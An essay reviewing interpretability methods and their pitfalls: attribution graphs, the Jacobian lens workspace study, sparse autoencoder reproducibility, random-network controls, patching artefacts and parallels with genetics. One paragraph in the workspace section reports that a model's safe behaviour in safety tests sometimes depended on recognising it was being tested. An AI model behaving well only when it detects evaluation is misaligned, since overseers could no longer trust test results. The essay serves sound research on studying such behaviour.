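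Researchers still study modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how the frequencies emerge from random starting values. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a result by Feucht and colleagues, who found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums.

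### Attribution graphs and a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. To trace how it gets from a prompt to an answer, they built a replacement model whose parts are easier to read:

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to do the work of the MLP blocks with 30 million latents, few of which are active at once.
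2. For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added error nodes for the part that the latents fail to reproduce, which remains unexplained.
3. They calculated how much each latent contributes to later latents and to the output, removed the minor contributions and grouped related latents by hand. The result is an attribution graph.

The researchers use the same transcoder for every prompt but vary the prompts and the interventions. In an intervention, they suppress or activate groups of latents in Claude itself to test hypotheses drawn from the graph.

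Researchers had found that Claude calculates 36 + 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that finds its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. They then looked at other texts that activated the latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. These included tables of astronomical measurements and citations of scientific journals. In one citation, of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year 1995, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the latent with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They left it to later work to explain how Claude recognises that such a text calls for addition.

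The rhyme experiment contradicted the researchers' explicit expectation that Claude would improvise, writing a line word by word and looking for a rhyme at the end. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

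Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break also changed the middle of the next line, so that it led up to "habit" instead. The same kind of intervention had no effect at any other token. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the planned word.

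Other researchers then asked how common such planning is, and had to decide what would count. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if it has a representation that helps cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. A model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming would qualify. By this standard, models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, but found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models.

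These results are compatible because the methods test different things. Reading a rhyme from the activations shows that the information is present. If activating a word changes the line, the model can use a planned word, though it might not have chosen one by itself. Steering also made models plan more in the stricter study. For Claude, there is better evidence: suppressing latents that were already active changed what it wrote. This makes a good case that Claude plans in some of its poems, but leaves open how widespread planning is.

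Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes and described them as a biased sample.

### The workspace study

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of whether language models have anything like a global workspace. They started from what a model could say. In global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that many other processes can read. A system should be able to report the information in its workspace, control it deliberately, reason with it and use it for many different tasks. This information should make up only a small part of everything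 the system processes.

Their instrument is the Jacobian lens. If a researcher changes an activation slightly, the final layer changes as well, both at the current token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these small changes. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J_ℓ for each layer *ℓ*. To read an activation *h*, they calculate

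lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where *norm* is the usual rescaling before the output, *W_U* turns the final layer into logits and *softmax* turns logits into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates what a model is generally in a position to say from what it happens to say in one text.

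When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted, but the lens showed words such as "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers the lens showed the model's next word instead.

The researchers had selected these representations only because the model could put them into words. They report being surprised that the same representations also had the other properties of a workspace. When they suppressed this part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out.

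During some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations sometimes made the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. Researchers now have to ask how much of a model's good behaviour in a test depends on the model recognising that it is being tested.

Another question was whether developers could change a model's unspoken reasoning by training what it would say about that reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the newly trained representations largely reversed the improvement. This supports the workspace idea more strongly than the word lists do, because the researchers used the idea to make a prediction that could have turned out wrong.

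Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study before publication. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, explains that two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had developed the workspace theory that inspired much of the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They mark the passages about findings that came after their first draft, so readers can see where the evidence changed.

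The title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper raises a broader question than their study claims to answer. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and they concede that the match with the theory is incomplete. In the brain, specialised processors compete to enter the workspace, which sends information back to them through recurrent connections. A transformer has no clearly separate input processors, and the sharing the researchers observed happens in a single pass through the layers. They could not tell whether competition within the model resembles the sudden "ignition" by which information is thought to enter the brain's workspace.

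### Surprises that come from the system

In the toy models and modular addition work, researchers studied the small networks themselves, so the pentagons and circles they found are real, but larger models may not contain them. The pentagon requires features that are about equally common, which seems unlikely for the features of ordinary language. The addition networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in their task favored base ten, whereas a language model learns from text full of decimal numbers. The circles may therefore reflect how the researchers presented the task more than how language models add.

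Researchers using attribution graphs or the Jacobian lens study the model of interest from the start, but they see it through an instrument. Attribution graphs keep the attention patterns fixed, so they cannot show why a head attends where it does. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when tracing how Claude finds the opposite of "small" in French, because an important step seemed to work by changing where heads attend. If many mechanisms work this way, they will be under-represented in the quarter of prompts that gave satisfying graphs.

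The results of a follow-up experiment can match a graph's predictions because of how the experiment was set up. When Lindsey and colleagues intervene, they hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that latents before that layer respond as the graph predicts. They therefore give most weight to changes in what Claude writes, as in the rhyme experiment. Some of those changes required unusually strong interventions. For example, to make Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to activate the synonym latents at six times their normal strength.

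The Jacobian lens describes every activation by ranking the words in the vocabulary, even when the activation represents something with no name. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. The finding that the workspace consists of unspoken words is therefore partly built into the method. The effects of suppressing those representations are less so, because they appear in what the model can do. Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they varied how they calculated the lens, for instance by freezing the attention patterns or averaging over fewer texts. But those versions also produce words, so their agreement is little evidence about any part of the model's reasoning that no word describes.

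## How do researchers tell a real feature from an artefact of the method?

An artefact is a result that comes from the procedure instead of the thing under study. Rheinberger warns against artefacts but gives no standard for recognising one. Interpretability researchers have some tests that Zamecnik's group lacked. They can retrain an autoencoder from a different starting point, repeat an analysis on an untrained network, or build a network whose workings they already know. A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another.

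### Training the autoencoder again

A sparse autoencoder starts with random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. If its latents correspond to features of the model, an autoencoder trained with a different seed should find the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP block, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. Latents have no set order, so the researchers first paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions of length one. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted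 a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

By this standard, the two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller proportion of their latents, and longer training increased the proportion.

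Many of the unmatched latents had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A second run may therefore not find the same latent, even if its description is convincing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that its latents should not be read as a list of the features the model truly uses.

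Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which latents fail to recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. For every latent in one of them, they calculated

reappearance rate = (number of other autoencoders with a similar latent) / 95

The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

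The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones and more often responded to spelling or punctuation. Removing them also had a much smaller effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the difference in how often they are active.

The part of the space that the unstable latents covered recurred, even though the individual latents did not. The three arrows in the plane from the first section show how this can happen. If a second autoencoder learns the same arrows turned by 60 degrees, each new arrow is 60 degrees from the nearest old one. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7, but both sets can represent every point in the plane. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts from theory that the starting weights and the penalty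 affect which individual directions an autoencoder picks within such a subspace more than they affect the subspace itself.

The recurring subspaces in GPT-2 have many more dimensions than a plane. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents filled about 60 per cent of the space, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. A researcher who knows only that a latent lies in that region therefore knows little about what it represents.

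A latent that recurs in every run may still be an artefact, because the same method can make the same mistake each time. Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and retraining with a new seed would not have revealed it. An autoencoder can also have more stable latents but reconstruct the activations less accurately. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, autoencoders with the older ReLU design had almost no unstable latents but explained 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for a design that keeps the *k* largest latents.

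### Changing the size of the autoencoder

Researchers also have to choose how many latents an autoencoder should have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size gives the right set of latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into simpler ones.

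Researchers tested for completeness by adding latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If the new latent repeats something the smaller autoencoder already represents, the reconstruction counts it twice and gets worse. If the latent adds something new, the reconstruction improves. In GPT-2 small, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and an autoencoder with 768 had nothing similar. The smaller one had missed the phrase altogether, and its average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on inputs where that latent was active, about twice the increase in the larger one.

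Larger autoencoders are more complete, but their latents are often less atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, and activate two of them for a blue square. One with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement because fewer latents are active, which is also why it favours absorption.

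To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It rewrote each of the 49,152 latents as a mixture of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

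The mixtures explained only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so they leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. They don't establish whether the model itself represents Einstein as one thing or as a combination. The study shows that the list of units depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

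### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a thousand tests on noise will give about fifty false positives.

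*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and proposes a similar check, in which researchers run their whole analysis on a network with random weights and see whether the analysis still produces an explanation. Such a network cannot contain a learned mechanism. In one demonstration, a version of the language model BERT with random weights processed 300 film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could use them to predict this better than chance.

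A correction for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations. It does not help with the classifier, because random weights still preserve information about the words in a review. The fairer comparison is therefore with random networks instead of chance. If a researcher analyses *B* random networks and *r* of them score at least as high as the trained one, the probability of such a result without training is about

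p = (r + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared several versions of each:

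- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for the tokens, left in place
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a word never had the same vector twice

Researchers trained autoencoders on trained and random versions of models of different sizes, and on a version with fresh noise. They had a language model describe a sample of latents from each and tested the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the version with fresh noise scored near chance. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models.

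The descriptions of latents in random networks scored highly because they were often correct. A random network turns the word "papers" into much the same vector every time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for it. In one model before training, a latent was active on "papers", and the language model described it as responding to that word in the sense of written documents. The autoencoder had picked up a regularity in the text that the random weights preserved, although the network had learned nothing about documents.

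To separate such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If *q* is the share of a latent's activity that falls on a given token, its entropy is

H = −(sum of q log q over all tokens)

A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of about 2.1. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

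Heap and colleagues show that the average description score cannot establish that a latent reflects something the model learned. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They also mention the possible objection that a random network does perform a simple computation, which the autoencoder may be describing faithfully. If so, the latent for "papers" is real, but it reflects the text and the architecture.

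Repeating the autoencoder training complements this control well. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across runs fell sharply, although many descriptions still scored well. A researcher who used only the description scores could have mistaken the random model for a trained one.

The choice of control also affects what researchers can conclude. For example, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything else tests whether a pattern was already present in the embeddings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several alternatives to full randomisation, such as resetting a single block or using a model from partway through training. Some require no retraining, so they are practical for large models.

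### When patching misleads

Training can produce a pattern that has no effect on what the model does. Researchers intervene on the pattern to test whether the model uses it, but an intervention can create an effect that does not occur when the model runs normally. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching a subspace can do this by activating a different pathway from the one the model normally uses.

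A network with three hidden units is enough to show the problem. Let *s* be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and suppose that the network calculates

h = (s, 0, s)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

Later layers don't use the first unit, and the second is always 0. The output *y* therefore equals *s*, and the information reaches *y* only through the third unit.

Suppose a researcher now patches the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a positive review into a negative one. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), and they differ by (2, 0, 2). The part of that difference along *v* is (1, 1, 0). Adding it to the negative review's activation gives

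(−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1)

and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, exactly what the network gives for a positive review. The researcher seems to have found where the network stores its judgement, but the direction doesn't include the third unit at all. The patch read the information from a unit that the network ignores and wrote it to a unit that is normally silent.

Two checks would expose the mistake. One is to patch the first or second unit alone, which leaves the output at −1. The other is to test whether any real input produces the patched activation (0, 1, −1), and none does.

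However, researchers can't reject every direction that includes an ignored unit. A network with h = (s, s) and y = h₁ stores *s* in two units but reads only the first. Patching along the diagonal changes (−1, −1) to (1, 1), an activation that a positive review actually produces. Patching the first unit alone has the same effect on the output. The diagonal is a reasonable description of how this network represents *s*, even though the second unit doesn't affect the output. To tell a real feature from an artefact, researchers can patch only the part that later layers read and check whether the effect remains.

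These checks are harder in a large model. Later layers may use a unit's output in some contexts and ignore it in others, and researchers rarely know every activation that real inputs can produce. Self-repair can also distort the results.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a sound intervention can fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations meet the standards that interpretability researchers use. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to calculate XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation.

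One group of researchers looked for circuits that calculate XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. They then tried to assign logical operations such as AND and OR to each circuit's units in ways that agreed with the units' activations, and found more than 500 ways per circuit on average.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that carry it out. In each test, called an interchange intervention, they ran the algorithm and the network on the same two inputs. They then copied one of the algorithm's intermediate values from the second run into the first, and did the same with the matching activations in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the algorithm and the network then give the same output. They tested two different algorithms, and each achieved perfect accuracy in several places in the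 network.

The 85 circuits are not 85 different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The numbers also don't apply to language models, where nobody can list all the candidates. But a researcher who stopped at the first perfect circuit would have had no sign that there were others.

Part of the problem is the mapping between the algorithm and the network. In the example that follows, a flexible mapping makes a wrong explanation fit perfectly. Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and one of its layers merely copies them, so that its activation is

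h = (a, b)

Later layers calculate XOR from this. Here are two explanations of what the layer holds:

- Explanation A: the layer holds *a* and *b*, and the network has yet to combine them.
- Explanation B: the layer holds *a* and the finished answer *d*, and later layers only pass *d* on.

To test explanation B, the researcher needs a rule for reading *d* from the activation. If any rule is allowed, this one will do:

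| Activation | a | d |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The researcher takes the input (0, 0) and changes *d* to 1 while keeping *a* at 0. The only activation with those values is (0, 1), so the researcher inserts it, and the network outputs 1, as explanation B predicts. Every other intervention also gives the predicted output, so explanation B has an accuracy of 100 per cent, the same as explanation A. However, this layer only copies its inputs, and XOR is calculated only in the researcher's table.

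Researchers can rule out explanation B by allowing only linear mappings. The four activations are the corners of a square, and the two corners where *d* is 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Explanation A is still allowed because a straight line can separate the corners by *a* or by *b*. This restriction assumes that networks represent things linearly, so it would also rule out a correct explanation of a network that represents something nonlinearly.

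*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a stronger result by Sutter and colleagues from 2025, that methods for aligning algorithms with networks can produce explanations even for random networks. This may be because, if every input leads to a different activation, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from its activation and compute whatever value the algorithm requires.

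The paper distinguishes two reasons why explanations are not unique. When a flexible method can fit the same observations in many ways, researchers can restrict the explanations they accept, for example by allowing only linear mappings. When the network itself contains several pathways that each produce the behaviour, researchers need more varied interventions to tell them apart. Preferring the simplest explanation helps, but sometimes two are equally simple.

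Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network, a view that Méloux and colleagues discuss. Explanations A and B do equally well on the interventions above, so someone who cared only about those could use either. But the choice matters to someone who wants to prevent the network from calculating XOR, because explanation B suggests that intervening at this layer would be too late.

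### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about whether a feature is real by testing their methods on a network whose workings they already know. They write a short program and compile it into the weights of a transformer, so they know which component carries out each step, and then check whether an interpretability method recovers the program. It is just as important to check that the method rejects programs the network does not run, because a wrong explanation could pass a test that looked only for a good fit.

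A method that fails on a compiled transformer is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on trained models, because a compiler can give each variable its own directions and each step its own component. Training does not enforce this separation. A network trained on ordinary text may store features in superposition or use one component for several jobs, and GPT-2 small has heads that act as backups for others.

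In a related test, Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to check their account of unstable latents. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other twenty all lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The latents for the features in the plane reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane itself more than expected by chance.

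All 100 features were real, so a latent's failure to recur does not prove that there was no feature to find. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one way instability can arise, but have not shown that it causes every unstable latent in a language model.

### Which claims each test supports

To match claims with evidence, Joshi and colleagues use a scale with three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their refusal example from the first section looks like this at each level:

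1. Association: the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request. Refusal is therefore readable from that layer, though the layer may have no part in producing it.
2. Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on average, over the prompts tested.
3. Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse. To establish this, researchers must also specify what would have stayed the same.

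If a latent recurs when researchers retrain the dictionary on a trained model with different seeds, and does not appear in comparable random models, they have good reason to say that a pattern exists and that training produced it. A latent that fails to recur may still reflect a real pattern that several latents share, in which case researchers should make the claim about the subspace rather than the individual latent.

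To show that the model uses the pattern, researchers need to intervene on it and check that the patch itself has not created a new pathway. This shows that the pattern matters but not what it does, a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also draws. None of the tests in this section shows that an explanation of a trained language model is the only one. Researchers can at best say which alternatives they considered and which ones their experiments ruled out.

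Joshi and colleagues ask for similar care when researchers extend a claim to new prompts or models. They want researchers to state what quantity they measured, which interventions they used and which explanations they still cannot tell apart. The properties being studied must also vary separately in the data. If every text that changes in sentiment also changes in topic, no method can separate a sentiment feature from a topic feature on that data alone, and a feature that seemed to track sentiment may fail on texts where only one of the two changes.

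How precise a claim has to be depends on its use. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model may require only the right subspace, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual directions. The recurring subspaces in GPT-2 might therefore be enough for some kinds of steering, even though their latents change with the seed.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends partly on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely. In a common pattern, researchers patched a component, observed an average effect and then called the result "the circuit".

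## How does the practice compare with genetics and molecular biology?

Interpretability researchers often describe their work as a kind of biology. Some of these comparisons only supply vocabulary, but others imply, for example, that networks have natural units or that the same units recur in different networks. The history of biology helps us judge those claims because biologists also worked with units they could not yet explain.

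### Cells and features

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, modelled their account of neural networks on cell theory. They began with three claims that Theodor Schwann made in 1839:

- The cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things.
- The cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms.
- Cells form freely, much as crystals do.

Biologists still accept the first two. The third was "horribly wrong", since new cells come from the division of existing ones. Olah and colleagues think it is worth stating a strong claim even if it may turn out to be false, and they made three of their own:

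- Features, meaning directions in activation space, are the fundamental units of neural networks.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They call this universality.

According to course slides from UC San Diego, Schwann saw a wide variety of structures under the microscope and treated them all as cells because they all seemed to form by a process like crystallisation. He was wrong about that process, but later biologists kept the category and justified it in other ways. Researchers who treat the latents of a sparse autoencoder as one kind of thing also need a justification, because latents differ greatly in what activates them and how often, and the one thing they certainly share is the training procedure that produced them.

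The evidence for universality was thin in 2020, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found the same two kinds of unit in several image networks. One kind detects curves. The other, which puzzled them at first, responds to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, which helps a network find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

Whether universality holds affects what research is worth doing. Olah and colleagues imagine a world in which every species has cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists there might stop studying cells in general and focus on a few important species. If networks vary as much, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

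Lindsey and colleagues also compare features to cells and their own tools to a microscope. They add that training, like evolution, is a simple process that produces intricate mechanisms. But they warn in a footnote that cells are well defined, whereas the notion of a feature is fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should investigate a sufficiently complex AI system as they would an organism, by dividing it into functional parts, locating these and manipulating them. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers had not predicted this error from ordinary testing, but they could explain it after finding units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written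 words. The example is a good argument for looking inside networks, though it gives no reason to think that their parts resemble cells.

### From Johannsen's "something" to DNA

Schwann could see cells, but geneticists worked with genes for decades without knowing what they were. Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he wanted it to express only the idea that "something" in the gametes (egg and sperm cells) helps to determine a property of the developing organism. He left open what that something was made of. An earlier version of the entry, which Rheinberger co-wrote, treats the gene as an epistemic object and adds that Johannsen distrusted talk of genes "for" a particular character.

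Researchers studied genes without seeing them by treating visible differences between organisms as signs of differences between genes. From 1910, Thomas Hunt Morgan bred mutant fruit flies and recorded which traits they inherited together. If two genes are inherited independently, their traits stay together half the time. Some pairs of traits in Morgan's flies stayed together more often than that, but not always. He concluded that the genes for these traits lay on the same chromosome, and that matching chromosomes sometimes exchange segments. The farther apart two genes are on a chromosome, the more often an exchange separates them.

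Morgan and his students used these frequencies to draw maps. Suppose that exchanges separate genes A and B in 5 per cent of offspring, B and C in 10 per cent, and A and C in about 15 per cent. Then B must lie between A and C on the chromosome. They could work this out without knowing what a gene was. In his Nobel address, Morgan said that for such experiments it made no difference whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle.

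The crosses supported only the modest claim that a difference in a gene causes one or more differences in the organism. Most genes affect many traits, and many genes influence each trait.

Other methods then began to show that genes were physical things. In the late 1920s Hermann Muller and others established that radiation causes mutations. In the 1930s researchers matched positions on Morgan's maps to visible bands on the chromosomes. But Muller admitted in 1950 that the core of gene theory lay "in the deep unknown", because no one could explain how a gene copies itself, including its mutations. The structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953, suggested how, since each of its two strands can serve as a template for a new partner. Research on protein synthesis, including the work on transfer RNA, then showed how a sequence of DNA specifies a protein.

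The concept of the gene soon became less clear. Geneticists had assumed that a gene was the unit that mutates, the unit that chromosomes exchange and the unit that has a function. Seymour Benzer mapped mutations inside single genes of a virus, found that these three units differ in size, and proposed a separate name for each. In the 1970s biologists discovered that many organisms have split genes. The cell cuts up and rejoins the RNA copies of these genes, sometimes in more than one way. In the sea snail *Aplysia*, a single stretch of DNA gives rise to eleven protein products. Biologists still use the word "gene", but they no longer have one definition that fits every case.

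### Is "feature" following the same course?

The terms "feature" and "gene" have similar early histories. Elhage and colleagues thought it unwise to commit early to a definition of "feature", and Johannsen had thought the same about "gene". Ablation and patching, like Morgan's crosses, support claims that changing one thing changes another. Joshi and colleagues object to calling a layer "the refusal mechanism" for much the same reason that Johannsen objected to speaking of genes "for" a character.

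Benzer's result also has a parallel in interpretability. A classifier may be able to read a property from a direction that the model doesn't use, and neither the direction the classifier reads nor one the model uses has to match a single latent. Researchers who call all three "features" assume that they coincide, as geneticists once assumed that the units of mutation, exchange and function were the same.

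But interpretability has had nothing like the forty years of genetics between Johannsen and DNA, when researchers who counted flies and researchers who examined chromosomes under microscopes produced compatible maps. The nearest equivalent for features would be independent methods producing the same list. So far, even the same method often produces different lists when applied twice, as Paulo and Belrose found when they retrained autoencoders with a new seed.

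Researchers use "feature" in several senses because they have yet to agree on what they are looking for, whereas "gene" became harder to define because biologists had learned so much about DNA. The comparison with genetics therefore doesn't justify treating the ambiguity of "feature" as a sign of progress.

Unlike the gene, a feature can't turn out to be made of an unknown substance, because researchers already know everything a network consists of. A general account of how networks arrange information could play the role that DNA played in genetics, if it explained why different tests pick out the directions they do. Superposition is a candidate, but it is still only a hypothesis for large language models.

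### Genes of unknown function

Biologists can know that a cell needs a gene without knowing what the gene does. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute described JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium whose synthetic genome they had cut down to little more than what it needs to grow. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that a first design, based on what biologists already knew about the genes, did not produce a living cell.

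The team then disrupted genes in a larger synthetic bacterium by inserting pieces of DNA into them. After four rounds, 240 genes had no insertions, so the bacterium apparently could not live without them. Another 432 often had insertions and seemed dispensable. Disrupting the remaining 229 slowed growth to varying degrees.

This procedure resembles ablating the components of a network one at a time, and it has the same weakness. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* mentions that a cell may survive the loss of either of two genes but not of both. Each gene then looks unnecessary when biologists test it alone, just as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. The growth medium can also change which genes a minimal cell needs, just as the choice of prompts can change which heads belong to a circuit.

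The finished genome had 473 genes, and the team could not give a specific function for 149 of them. *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* divides these into two groups. Biologists could infer something general about 84, for example that the protein binds to DNA or sits in the cell membrane, but could not do so for the other 65.

*Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* reports that researchers have since used computational methods to propose functions for 66 of the 149 genes, including 24 that may code for transporters (proteins that carry substances across the membrane). *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* gives a newer count, in which about 15 per cent of the 438 protein-coding genes, or roughly 66, have unknown functions. It offers predictions for about a quarter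 of these.

The counts of unexplained genes (149, then 66, then about 50) may not be comparable. The figure of 66 is almost exactly the size of the original group about which nothing was known, so it may leave out genes that have a general description. The proposed functions are also computational predictions, so they do not show how many functions experiments have confirmed.

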